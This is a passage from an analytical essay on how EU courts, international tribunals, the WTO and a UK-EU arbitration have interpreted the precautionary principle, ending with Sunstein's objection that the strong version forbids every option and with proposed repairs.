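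This permission to act is conditional, though. On the day Bayer lost its first case, the General Court struck down most of the Commission's restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed their consequences beforehand, as the fourth of the Communication's tests requires.

The principle has acted more as a limit on national governments. In 2000 Italy suspended trade in foods from several types of genetically modified maize that had reached the market through a simplified EU procedure. In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a state could do this only after a risk assessment as complete as the circumstances allowed, and it repeated that hypothetical risks were not enough. It also rejected the argument that the simplified procedure violated the precautionary principle.

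Italy tried again in 2013, with a ban on growing MON 810, a maize that makes its own insecticide. Giorgio Fidenato, a farmer who supports the technology, planted it anyway and was prosecuted. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific agency for food and pesticides, had found no new evidence of danger. In *Fidenato* (C-111/16, 2017), the Court of Justice ruled that the general principle in the food law could not by itself support an emergency ban on an authorised genetically modified product. The specific law on such products set a higher standard, requiring evidence that the maize was likely to pose a serious risk. A government therefore cannot rely on the general principle alone to override an approval when legislators have already built precaution into the approval procedure.

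The principle is harder to use as a duty that forces an institution to be more careful. Sweden succeeded in doing this in 2007, when the General Court annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat. Leonelli describes the court's method as a "quantitative threshold" approach, in which judges look for a breach of some measurable limit and don't rule on whether an uncertain risk is worth running. In the paraquat case, one field study had found exposure above the regulators' own acceptable level for people spraying it.

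*Blaise* (C-616/17, 2019) arose from the prosecution of activists in the Ariège, in southern France, who had damaged containers of weedkiller in a shop to warn people about glyphosate, the active ingredient. The activists pleaded necessity and the precautionary principle, and the criminal court asked the Court of Justice whether the EU's pesticide regulation was itself precautionary enough. The questions concerned, among other things, the combined effects of several chemicals, the use of safety studies supplied by the manufacturers, and the apparent lack of long-term toxicity tests on finished products.

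In *Blaise*, the Court of Justice accepted that the principle binds the legislature, which must create rules that give the authorities enough information to assess the risks to health, but it found nothing in the questions that would invalidate the regulation. Paulini objects that the court set a standard without really applying it, because it checked whether the regulation was adequate in general and ignored problems in how the authorities carried it out. The objection is fair. However, the court defended the regulation by reading it strictly, as forbidding approval unless the applicant shows that at least one typical use of a finished product is safe, including in the long term. Campaigners could now hold the Commission to that reading.

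### The pesticide and maize rulings of 2025 and 2026

In 2018 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) identified four critical areas of concern about the insecticide cypermethrin, but in 2021 the European Commission renewed its approval with conditions. The campaign group PAN Europe asked the Commission to review the decision. The Commission refused, and PAN Europe challenged the refusal in the General Court and lost. On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice reversed much of that judgment and annulled part of the refusal.

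The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest* (2026) summarises the reasons. The Commission had relied on safety measures for farmers to protect insects other than the pests, without verifying that the measures were realistic, and it could not leave that check to the member states. It also had no evidence that anyone had assessed the long-term toxicity of a finished product. The General Court had allowed the Commission to infer from the silence of EFSA and the reporting member state that there was no problem, but the Court of Justice held that, under the precautionary principle, "there is no presumption" that a pesticide is harmless. Long-term toxicity needs specific tests, and an assessment must consider how the ingredients interact.

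The judges annulled the refusal to review cypermethrin's approval. They did not annul the approval itself or rule that the insecticide is dangerous. According to PAN Europe's *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement*, the Commission took seven months to respond and then opened a further procedure to examine the evidence, which leaves cypermethrin on the market in the meantime. PAN Europe calls this a refusal to respect the court.

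The Commission normally approves a pesticide substance for up to ten years and renews it for up to fifteen, but it can extend an approval past its expiry date while a delayed safety review is under way. In three judgments of 19 November 2025, a month before the cypermethrin judgment, the General Court held that the Commission may not grant these extensions automatically or systematically, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025). The Commission must now examine each case and grant no more time than the review needs. One of the cases involved dimoxystrobin, a fungicide whose approval the Commission had extended seven times before declining to renew it. PAN Europe's *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026), a letter to the Commission, objects that the Commission has since proposed extensions for many more substances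 and that, despite giving individual justifications, it is continuing its old practice.

Both sets of judgments enforce the burden of proof that the pesticide regulation already placed on manufacturers. They leave the *Pfizer* tests unchanged, and the Court of Justice repeated in December that the Commission has broad discretion in complex scientific questions. Officials need evidence that a product may be harmful in order to restrict it, but before they approve a pesticide they need evidence that it is safe. The manufacturer should therefore not get approval if the necessary study is missing.

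Fidenato went back to court over MON 810 after Italy fined him for growing it in two provinces, and this time he lost. In 2015 the EU had changed the law so that a member state could ask for its territory to be left out of a crop's authorisation. If the company holding the authorisation did not object within 30 days, the state did not have to justify its request. On 5 February 2026 the Court of Justice upheld this arrangement because growing crops is closely tied to local land use, the company had tacitly consented, and consumers could still buy products made from the maize. If a company does object, the state must give compelling grounds.

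Italy's ban on MON 810 was unlawful in 2017 because it was justified as a precaution against a danger Italy could not show. A later ban was lawful in 2026 even though no danger was alleged. The evidence required for a precautionary ban had not changed, but politicians had created another way to impose a ban without that evidence.

### Fifteen cases compared

In *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, Garnett and Parsons (2017) examined whether EU institutions apply the principle consistently. They searched the EU's legal database and found the phrase "precautionary principle" in 113 directives, regulations and decisions and in 109 judgments. From these they picked eight pieces of legislation, three regulatory decisions and four judgments in disputes between member states and the EU. They rated each case on the severity of the harm, the evidence required and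 the strictness of the measure, then placed it on a scale from weak to strong.

| Strength of precaution | Legislation | Regulatory decisions and judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Release of GMOs; cross-border movement of GMOs; pesticide machinery | None |
| Moderate to strong | None | BSE export ban |
| Moderate | Hazardous substances in electronics; General Food Law; alien species in fish farming | None |
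| Weak to moderate | None | Dutch limits on creosote |
| Weak | Offshore oil and gas safety; food flavourings | Austrian GMO ban; antimicrobials on poultry; Danish rules on fruit juice; German rules on mineral wool; Dutch rules on fortified cereal |

The decisions and judgments were fairly consistent. The institutions demanded firm evidence where the harm was small, but accepted much less for BSE, which could kill people, and upheld a complete export ban. The legislation was less consistent. Garnett and Parsons rated the potential harm as severe for GMOs, offshore drilling and flavourings, yet the GMO laws required relatively little evidence of a threat, while the laws on drilling and flavourings required a great deal. Garnett and Parsons conclude that lawmakers did not consistently follow the Commission's guidance, and that the courts came closer to it by insisting on plausible evidence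 of a hazard. Full comparisons of costs and benefits were rare in the legislation, decisions and judgments.

The study is useful but supports only limited conclusions. Garnett and Parsons chose cases for what they might illustrate, not at random, so the proportions in the table mean little. Some of the apparent inconsistency may come from comparing different problems. The offshore directive, for example, is mostly about preventing a known danger, oil rig explosions. Four of the five weak cases tested a national rule that obstructed trade inside the EU, and the courts may have been protecting the single market more than setting a general standard of proof. The fifth seems misclassified. In 2008 the Council refused to allow antimicrobial washes on poultry carcasses, which kept a restriction in place, but Garnett and Parsons record it as the rejection of a ban. They disclose that the research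 was funded by Syngenta, a pesticide maker that was then suing the Commission over the neonicotinoid restrictions.

### What the courts leave to politicians

EU judges review precautionary measures for "manifest error". They check whether the institution followed the procedure, stated the facts accurately, gave reasons and stayed within its powers. They do not choose between competing scientific opinions. They leave politicians to decide how much risk society should accept, whether to act now or wait for more research, and which of the measures that would achieve their aim to adopt.

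Segnana thinks this is the right division of labour, because scientists who cannot establish whether a risk is real have no special authority to say whether the public should run it. Leonelli agrees that the courts have good reasons for restraint but sees a drawback, which is that judges will not rule on whether an uncertain risk is socially acceptable, even though the principle is fundamentally about that question. A challenger who thinks a government has been reckless must therefore point to a broken rule, a missing study or an exceeded limit.

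*Pfizer* illustrates how much discretion this leaves. The scientific committee had advised that the Danish evidence did not justify a ban. If the Council had followed that advice and left virginiamycin in animal feed, a court applying the same standard would probably have upheld that decision too. Outside the fields where a product needs approval before sale, EU law lets politicians act early against a threat supported by some scientific evidence, but it usually also lets them wait. The courts have not set a probability of catastrophe at which waiting becomes unlawful.

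## The principle in international law

The European Union's courts mostly decide whether an institution was allowed to act early, while international courts more often hear a state's complaint that another state has been careless. No treaty binds every state to take precautions against every kind of threat, so the argument is usually about customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. One well-established customary rule requires a state to try to prevent significant environmental harm beyond its borders. Lawyers disagree about whether precaution is a separate customary rule or only part of what this duty requires.

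### The duty to prevent harm across borders

The duty to prevent harm across borders goes back to a dispute over fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that damaged land in Washington State. In 1941 the arbitrators ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes such injury. But they limited the rule to cases with serious consequences and "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury, so a government could wait for proof of harm without breaking it.

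The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has since developed this into a duty to act before the harm occurs. In 1996 it applied the duty to areas outside any state's control, such as the high seas. On 23 July 2025, in an advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly, the court applied the duty to the climate. Advisory opinions are not binding, but lawyers treat them as authoritative statements of the law. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) contains the court's fullest account of how the duty works.

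The duty arises as soon as there is a risk of significant harm to the environment, even if no harm has occurred yet. The court assesses the probability and severity of the harm together, and a state has to do more as either increases. An unlikely disaster can therefore trigger the duty if it would be severe enough, although the court gave no formula for weighing probability against severity.

States owe due diligence, which is a standard of care and not a guarantee that no harm will occur. According to the court, a state must have suitable laws and enforce them against private companies as well as its own agencies. It must also seek out the scientific information it needs to judge the risk, assess the effects of risky projects in advance, and notify and consult other states where necessary. Rich states have to do more than poor ones, and the standard rises as knowledge improves. The price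 of a technology can also affect whether it is reasonable to expect a state to use it.

For the oil-eating microbe, the firm's home government would need a permit system for such releases and inspectors to enforce it. It would also have to make sure that someone assessed the chance of spread along the coast, and warn neighbouring countries if that chance was significant. If the government did all this properly, it would not have broken the duty even if the microbe spread.

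It used to be less clear whether a careless government breached the main duty if it caused no harm, because the court's earlier judgments seemed to require actual damage. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the legal scholar Jutta Brunnée argues that the climate opinion removes this doubt, because the judges wrote that a failure to take appropriate action can be wrongful whether or not it causes harm. A state would have to prove harm only to claim compensation. The court also held that every state has a legal interest in the duty to protect the climate system, so a state can complain without having suffered any special injury. Both points matter for threats whose first proven harm might be a catastrophe.

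### Tuna, plutonium and pulp

The duty of prevention applies once a risk exists, but it does not specify how much evidence is needed to show that one exists. In three cases between 1999 and 2010, states argued that the precautionary principle answered this question, but the judges avoided saying that it did.

The first case concerned southern bluefin tuna, a heavily depleted species. Japan had started an experimental fishing programme on top of its normal catch, and said the results would show whether the stock was recovering. Australia and New Zealand thought the experiment itself endangered the stock. In 1999 they asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg set up under the UN's 1982 convention on the oceans, to order Japan to stop the experiment until arbitrators could hear the dispute.

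The ITLOS judges wrote that they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but they ordered limits on the catch as a matter of urgency and told all three countries to act with "prudence and caution". They applied precaution in substance by acting on a serious threat without settling the science. Their reasoning did not mention a precautionary principle, although Australia and New Zealand had relied on it. The order lasted only a year because the arbitrators decided in 2000 that they had no jurisdiction and revoked it.

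In 2001 Ireland asked the same tribunal to stop Britain from opening the MOX plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, which would make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium. Ireland argued that the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on Britain to show that the plant would do no harm. The judges did not rule on this argument. They declined to stop the plant from opening because they found no urgent need to do so in the short time before an arbitration tribunal could take over. But they held that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to exchange information, monitor the risks and work out ways to prevent pollution. The tribunal had used the same phrase two years earlier when it halted a fishing programme. The International Court of Justice cited the MOX order in 2025, but only on the duty of states to co-operate.

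In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice considered whether a precautionary approach reverses the burden of proof. Argentina had objected to a pulp mill that Uruguay had allowed on its bank of the river the two countries share. Argentina argued that their treaty governing the river took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove the mill would not cause significant damage. The court accepted that a precautionary approach "may be relevant in the interpretation and application" of the treaty, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof, so Argentina had to prove its own claims. Argentina won on procedural grounds because Uruguay had not properly informed the joint river commission, but it lost its claims about pollution.

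The judgment rejects the claim, made by strong versions of the principle, that precaution automatically puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with a project. A treaty can still put it there expressly. Without such a treaty, a state that fears its neighbour's project must bring the evidence itself, even though the neighbour usually has most of it. The duty to assess a project's effects in advance partly compensates for this, because it makes the neighbour investigate the risks. In the same judgment, the court said that general international law may now require such an assessment where an industrial project risks significant harm across a border.

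### The seabed opinion

The clearest statement in favour of precaution came from an advisory case about deep-seabed mining. Companies that want to explore the seabed outside national waters need a state to sponsor them, and in 2008 the Pacific island countries Nauru and Tonga each sponsored one. Freestone (2011), in *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, points out that Nauru had fewer than 10,000 people and an economy of about $34 million a year. Nauru began to worry about what it would owe if its company caused serious damage. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates this mining, asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS for advice.

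In ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the chamber unanimously answered that a sponsoring state must do its utmost to ensure that its company follows the rules, but does not have to guarantee it. If the state has taken all necessary and appropriate measures, it is not liable for the company's failures. Poor countries have the same environmental obligations as rich ones, because otherwise mining companies might seek out the most lenient sponsor.

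The chamber then gave two reasons why a sponsoring state must also take precautions. The narrower one was that the Authority's mining regulations require states to apply the precautionary approach as set out in the Rio Declaration. The declaration is not binding, but the regulations are, so they make this approach an obligation for states that sponsor seabed exploration.

The other reason, in paragraph 131, applies even where the regulations do not. The chamber held that precaution is "an integral part" of a sponsoring state's duty of due diligence. The state must therefore take all appropriate measures where scientific evidence about an activity's effects is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A state that disregarded those risks would fail in its due diligence. In support, the chamber cited the tuna order and said that the link between due diligence and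 precaution was implicit in the words "prudence and caution".

In paragraph 135, the chamber observed that precaution appeared in a growing number of treaties and other instruments, many of them modelled on the Rio Declaration, and concluded that this had "initiated a trend" towards making the approach part of customary international law. It did not say that the approach was already customary law. Freestone still called the opinion historic, because it endorsed a legal obligation to apply precaution and would itself strengthen the trend.

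As evidence of the trend, the judges cited the spread of the wording through treaties, the Authority's own regulations and the remark in *Pulp Mills* that precaution may be relevant. This is a weakness, because they did not examine how states behave when the science is uncertain, which is the more usual way to establish custom. If each court relies on a cautious remark by the previous one, the rule can seem to grow stronger without anyone having checked whether states follow it.

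The opinion did not stop the mining companies. As French (2011), in *From the Depths*, reports, the Authority approved both applications that July.

### Paragraphs 293 and 294

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea addressed precaution again in May 2024, in an advisory opinion on climate change requested by a group of small island states. It advised that greenhouse gas emissions pollute the sea and that states must use due diligence to reduce them. The tribunal called this standard "stringent" because the risks are so serious. It also linked the duty to precaution, so a state may not ignore a risk because the evidence is incomplete.

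The International Court of Justice gave its own climate opinion fourteen months later. Many of the participating states had asked whether they must take precautions. The court answered mainly in two paragraphs, which lawyers on both sides can cite.

Under paragraph 293, states "are required to" take appropriate measures where there is reliable scientific evidence of a risk of significant harm, but where the science is uncertain, they "should" not refrain from prevention or delay it. The court cites the Rio Declaration and the climate convention to support the second statement. In legal drafting, "should" is normally weaker than "required", and the judges could easily have used the same verb if they had wanted the same obligation in both situations.

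Paragraph 294 then seems to restore the obligation. The court agrees with the Seabed Disputes Chamber that a state would not meet its duty of due diligence if it disregarded plausible indications of potential risks, and that precaution is in that sense an integral part of the duty. But in the next sentence the court concludes, more guardedly, that the precautionary approach or principle, "where applicable, guides States" in working out what standard of conduct their duty to prevent significant harm requires.

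Brunnée relies on the first part. The court adopted the chamber's reasoning, which concerned states that sponsor seabed mining, and applied it to the general duty that binds every state. Since disregarding a plausible risk breaches a customary duty, precaution is already binding, and it makes little practical difference whether it is also a separate customary rule. A government accused of carelessness could not defend itself by saying that the danger was unproven.

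The other reading rests on the word "guides" and has support elsewhere in the opinion. The court identifies the duty to prevent significant harm and the duty to co-operate as the customary rules most relevant to climate change. It lists precaution separately, with sustainable development and equity, as a principle that helps to interpret the rules. It says these principles "do not constitute standalone obligations" within the climate treaties. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, describes the opinion similarly, treating precaution as one of seven elements that determine what due diligence requires and as one of several guiding principles.

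The second reading fits the text better. The court had an obvious opportunity to declare a new customary rule, since states had argued the point before it, but it chose other words. It did give precaution a higher status than the polluter-pays principle, which it left out of the applicable law.

The two readings often lead to the same result for environmental threats, because a state that ignores a plausible warning is in breach under either. But if precaution were a free-standing rule, a state could invoke it where the duty of prevention does not apply. Under the narrower reading, the state must first show a risk of significant environmental harm, which is one reason lawyers dispute how far these duties extend to threats such as advanced AI.

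Neither reading settles what counts as "disregarding" a risk. A government that never asks about a plausible danger has clearly disregarded it, but one that studies the danger and decides to accept it could argue that it has done its duty. The seabed opinion suggests a stricter view, since it requires states to take all appropriate measures to prevent damage, not just consider it. But no court has yet found a state in breach for weighing an uncertain risk and reaching the wrong decision. The phrase "plausible indications" is just as unclear. It requires less than proof and presumably excludes speculation, much like the test in *Pfizer*, but the opinions give no example of what would fail it.

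The court also did not need to decide what states must do when the evidence is thin, because it described the risk to the climate as "indisputably established". Judges in a future dispute about a poorly understood technology could rely on the two paragraphs or treat them as a passing remark.

The court hinted at a change in the burden of proof in one remark. It wrote that a state that is outside the climate treaties and does not co-operate with their members has the full burden of showing that its policies meet its customary duties. Foster wonders whether this signals a reversal of the usual rule, which would be a large step from *Pulp Mills*. But the remark concerns a state that stays outside a nearly universal effort against a proven danger, so it would be risky to infer much from it.

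### Custom, camps and the High Seas Treaty

The argument over custom is much older than these opinions. *From Abundance to Indeterminacy* (Pedersen 2014) calls the two sides the "custom camp" and the "no-custom camp". The custom camp includes leading textbook writers and several judges writing in individual opinions. In 1995 Geoffrey Palmer, dissenting in a case about French nuclear tests, thought the principle might already have become customary law. In 2006 Raúl Vinuesa, a judge in an early stage of the *Pulp Mills* case, called it "a rule of law within general international law as it stands today". Neither view prevailed in the court's decisions.

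The best argument for this view is that states have put precaution into many environmental treaties. It is hard to see why they would keep doing so if they did not accept it as a standard for their conduct.

Sceptics answer that some of the texts permit action while others require it, and that their harm thresholds differ. If states have agreed on a word but not on what it requires, they have no common rule that could be part of custom. Practice is also uneven. The American legal scholar Daniel Bodansky has warned that a government lawyer who based predictions on the supposed customary rules of environmental law would be committing "malpractice". In 2013 the arbitrators in a dispute between India and Pakistan over a dam on a tributary of the Indus declined to adopt a precautionary approach, because they did not want to take over the policymakers' job of balancing environmental change against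 other priorities.

Pedersen thinks both camps make a mistake. One engages in "precaution spotting", treating each appearance of the word as further proof. The other overlooks the difference between a rule, such as a speed limit, and a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully. A standard can be law even when people disagree about what it requires in a given case. The duty to prevent harm across borders is vague and states often break it, yet hardly anyone denies that it is customary law. Pedersen's "perhaps cynical" explanation for the difference is that the International Court of Justice has confirmed that duty but not precaution. The explanation still holds eleven years later, because the court has since issued an opinion in which it could have confirmed precaution and did not.

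The comparison with careful driving works quite well for the weak version of the principle, because a standard under which states must not ignore plausible dangers is no vaguer than due diligence. The comparison works less well for the strong versions, since a rule that shifts the burden of proof or forbids an activity needs clear conditions for when it applies.

States negotiating the High Seas Treaty chose not to settle the terminology. The 2023 treaty, officially the agreement on marine biological diversity of areas beyond national jurisdiction (BBNJ Agreement), has been in force since January 2026. Under Article 7, its parties shall be guided by a list of principles and approaches, including "the precautionary principle or precautionary approach, as appropriate". This wording lets governments that insist on a principle and those that accept only an approach sign the same text. Like the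 court's opinion, the article uses the language of guidance.

The treaty's rules on environmental assessment are more concrete. A state must screen a planned activity on the high seas if the activity may have more than a minor or transitory effect, or if its effects are unknown or poorly understood. If the screening gives reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution or other significant harm, the state must carry out a full assessment. The rules therefore require states to investigate activities whose effects are poorly understood, but do not require a ban on that ground alone.

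### Food, health and world trade

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed to limit barriers to each other's goods, so when one blocks an import as a precaution, the exporting member can demand a justification. The WTO agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, lets each country choose its own level of protection but normally requires it to base its measures on a scientific assessment of the risk.

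Article 5.7 is the exception for cases where such an assessment is not yet possible. WTO judges have derived four conditions from it, and a measure must meet all of them:

- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The country bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
- It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

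Like the EU's food law, the article permits provisional measures but does not require them. Under the last two conditions, a country has to try to learn more, so it cannot use ignorance as a permanent excuse.

In a 2003 case about American apples, Japan defended its import restrictions as a precaution against fire blight, a disease of fruit trees. The WTO's Appellate Body held that the first condition of Article 5.7 is met only when the available evidence does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk, and that scientific uncertainty alone is not enough. Researchers had studied fire blight for a long time, so Japan could not use the exception merely because some doubt remained. A much-studied hazard on which experts still disagree may therefore fall outside Article 5.7.

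A country can still rely on the experts it finds more convincing, if their work amounts to a proper assessment. In *EC-Hormones*, which the Appellate Body decided in January 1998, the United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The Appellate Body accepted that a responsible government may act in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists, especially where lives are at stake. It also said panels should remember that governments commonly act from prudence where the damage could be irreversible. But it excluded purely theoretical uncertainty, which always remains, from the risks to be assessed.

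The EU lost because its studies dealt with the cancer risk of the hormones in general and not with the residues in meat. One expert, George Lucier, estimated that out of a million women, about 110,000 would develop breast cancer, perhaps one of them from eating meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body found this insufficient because Lucier had not based the estimate on studies of hormone residues in meat. It objected to the evidence for the estimate and not to the size of the risk, so the ruling does not set a minimum probability.

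The EU had also argued that the precautionary principle was a rule of customary law. The United States replied that it was at most an approach. The Appellate Body thought it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to decide. The answer would not have changed the result. The EU had not relied for this ban on Article 5.7, which partly reflects the principle, and a general principle could not override the treaty's explicit requirement of a risk assessment. Deciding was presumably imprudent because a trade body would have been settling a question of environmental law that states, scholars and other courts were still arguing over.

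A WTO panel reached a similar result in 2006 in *EC-Biotech*, a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina about the EU's treatment of genetically modified crops. The EU had in effect stopped approving these crops between 1999 and 2003, and six member states had banned products that the EU had already approved. One of these bans was the Italian suspension that the Court of Justice had considered in *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia*. The panel found that the halt in approvals had caused undue delay. It rejected the national bans because the EU's own scientific committees had been able to assess the products, so the evidence was sufficient and Article 5.7 did not apply.

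The EU again invoked the precautionary principle, and the panel again declined to rule on its status. The panel noted that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law, and that it could resolve the dispute without settling the question. The EU also pointed to the Cartagena Protocol, which lets a country refuse genetically modified organisms when the science is uncertain. The panel held that it did not have to take the protocol into account, because the complaining countries were not parties to it.

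A panel writing today would have to discuss the 2011 and 2025 opinions, but it could reach the same result, because neither opinion declares a customary rule or would override the text of Article 5.7. The law on that article has since become slightly more favorable to precaution. In a 2008 sequel to the hormones dispute, the Appellate Body accepted that new findings can make previously sufficient evidence insufficient, even if they do not overturn the earlier science. A country that finds a reason to doubt an old safety assessment can therefore take provisional measures while it investigates.

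### The sandeel ruling

In 2024 the United Kingdom closed its part of the North Sea to fishing for sandeels, small fish that seabirds and larger fish eat. Most of the affected boats came from the EU, mainly from Denmark. The EU challenged the closure under its post-Brexit trade agreement with the UK, so this time it was attacking an environmental measure rather than defending one. Three arbitrators decided the case on 28 April 2025 and gave their reasons in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025).

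The agreement requires fishing measures to be based on the "best available scientific advice". It also requires both sides to have regard to several principles, including the precautionary approach, under which a lack of adequate scientific information does not justify postponing conservation measures. Britain argued that precaution would justify the closure even if its science fell short. The EU replied that a government cannot rely on uncertainty when it could reasonably have obtained better advice. Britain partly agreed, accepting that a government which deliberately avoids readily available information cannot invoke precaution in good faith.

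The arbitrators agreed that precaution can apply where the science is uncertain or inadequate. They found the scientific advice good enough, so they did not have to decide whether precaution can justify a measure that rests on poor advice. The EU mainly challenged a computer model of the North Sea food web. To estimate the effects of a closure, British scientists had assumed that 58% of the sandeel catch came from British waters. They had no data on where Norwegian boats fished and left them out, and the EU put the correct figure at 39%. At 39%, the predicted growth in the total mass of seabirds would fall from about 7% to about 4%. The arbitrators thought that the model probably overstated the benefits and that the scientists could have been more rigorous. But they did not consider the flaw serious enough, on its own, to disqualify the advice, and they upheld the scientific basis of the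 whole closure.

They asked whether the advice was objective, transparent, methodical and based on evidence, and whether the measure was rationally connected to it. Like the EU's own judges, they did not choose between scientific opinions. They also held that "available" advice includes advice a government could reasonably have obtained at the time, which gives governments a reason to look for it.

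The closure then had to be proportionate. The arbitrators assessed its two parts separately because ministers in London and Edinburgh had decided on them separately. The Scottish closure passed, but the English one failed, even though ministers had estimated the losses to EU boats, considered whether the boats could catch other fish, and consulted the public on smaller closures, which officials feared would push the fishing into neighbouring waters.

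The English ministers had not properly considered the EU's legal right, under the trade agreement, to full access for its boats to British waters, for sandeels among other species, during an adjustment period that ran until June 2026. The papers given to ministers mentioned access only in a brief statement that the closure would not breach any obligation. They contained no assessment of the EU's interest in a stable transition, or of what would be lost by waiting until the period was over. The arbitrators treated the right of access as separate from the money the boats would lose, and held that ministers had to take it into account.

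Britain acted on imperfect evidence to protect an ecosystem. It lost half of the proportionality argument because of how the English ministers had reached their decision, not because of the evidence. Ministers could still, in principle, close the same waters if they made a new decision that took the access rights seriously.

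## The objection that precaution forbids everything, and the record of its use

Precautions often shift a risk or create a new one, as British officials feared smaller sandeel closures would. The best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that the strong version therefore forbids every decision, including the decision to do nothing.

### Sunstein's argument

Sunstein aims the argument at a very demanding principle, under which governments must regulate anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. The danger must have some scientific plausibility, but not much. The argument then runs as follows:

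1. The strong version forbids any step that creates a possible risk of serious harm.
2. Leaving an activity unregulated creates such a risk.
3. Regulating the activity creates such risks too.
4. The strong version therefore forbids regulating, not regulating, and everything in between.

Most of the dispute is about the claim that regulation itself creates risks. It can take away benefits, as when a requirement for long drug trials protects patients from bad drugs but also delays their access to good ones. It can also push people towards substitutes that carry their own risks. Some asbestos substitutes can cause cancer too, and a country that closes its nuclear plants may burn more coal. Finally, regulation costs money, which can leave people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy.

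The effect of cost is the most disputed of these. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, cites estimates that regulation causes one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million it costs, but endorses none of them. His example is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the old limit of 50 parts per billion might allow more than a hundred deaths a year. The new limit of 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five or six lives. At $7 million per death, the expense could cause nearly 30 deaths a year. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency also worried that the cost would close some water companies and leave their customers using private wells, whose water can contain even more arsenic. Anyone who has to avoid every plausible risk of death can therefore neither keep the old limit nor adopt the new one.

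A regulator with the same figures could still choose between the limits by comparing their worst cases. A hundred deaths are worse than thirty, so the regulator would choose the stricter limit. This would no longer be applying the strong version of the principle, which treats a plausible risk as enough to forbid a step. Sunstein himself recommends comparing risks.

The argument also assumes that the principle applies to regulations as it does to any other activity. The Wingspread Statement covers "an activity" that raises threats, and its drafters plainly had factories and chemicals in mind, so a defender could say that the principle does not apply to regulations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a moral case for this asymmetry. A government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to do them good, so it is worse for a regulator to cause harm than to forgo a benefit.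 That may justify slow drug approval, but it does not justify a regulation that itself makes people ill, for example by sending them to a contaminated well. Many people will reject the distinction even for drugs, since a patient who dies waiting for a good drug has lost as much as one who dies from a bad drug.

### Why the principle seems to give guidance

Many governments believe the precautionary principle can guide their decisions, which is hard to explain if it forbids everything. Sunstein offers a psychological explanation, that people apply the principle to the risks they notice and overlook the others.

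One reason is that people dislike losing what they have more than they like an equal gain, so the possible side effects of a genetically modified crop worry them more than the malnutrition it might prevent. They also tend to think of nature as benign and to blame human intervention for most dangers. They judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example (the availability heuristic), so plane crashes worry them more than heat waves, which get little publicity.

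When an outcome is frightening enough, people may stop asking how likely it is. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, many took precautions far greater than the danger justified, and those who drove further to avoid the sniper probably increased their risk. People also tend to look at one problem at a time and overlook the effects a new rule has elsewhere.

These habits explain why people might misapply the principle, but they do not show that any particular precaution is wrong. They can also lead to too little precaution. Sunstein accepts that officials can be short-sighted and that many people are unrealistically optimistic, so a principle that draws attention to neglected dangers may do some good in practice. The availability heuristic makes people especially likely to neglect unprecedented threats, because nobody can recall an example. Sunstein replies that there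 are neglected interests on both sides. For example, the people who stand to gain most from genetically modified food are poor and easy to overlook.

### Attempts to repair the principle

Defenders usually reply that Sunstein has attacked an implausible version of the principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the economist Alan Randall, finds two hidden assumptions in his argument: that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal.

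The complaint about triggers is right about the Rio Declaration, which covers only serious or irreversible damage. But the Wingspread Statement has no such limit, so the version Sunstein criticizes does exist. The complaint about equal risks seems irrelevant, because the strong version, as Sunstein defines it, does not let the regulator compare risks. It forbids every option with a plausible risk of serious harm, even if one is a thousand times more dangerous than another.

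One repair is to restrict the principle to a defined class of harms, such as catastrophes, as Sunstein later proposed. Most of the examples above would then no longer apply. Slow drug approval, for instance, can lead to many deaths but does not threaten a large part of humanity. Precautions would conflict less often, but the remaining conflicts would be serious. A nuclear meltdown could be a catastrophe, but so could severe climate change, to which burning coal instead would contribute. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) gives the example of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. It might make a climate catastrophe less likely but some unforeseen disaster more likely. A principle that forbids any plausible risk of catastrophe would forbid both using it and refusing to use it.

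To deal with such conflicts, Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* sets out a method for choosing a version of the principle. It requires *consistency*, which rules out any version that forbids the precaution it recommends, and *efficiency*, which favours the least costly precaution that meets the first requirement.

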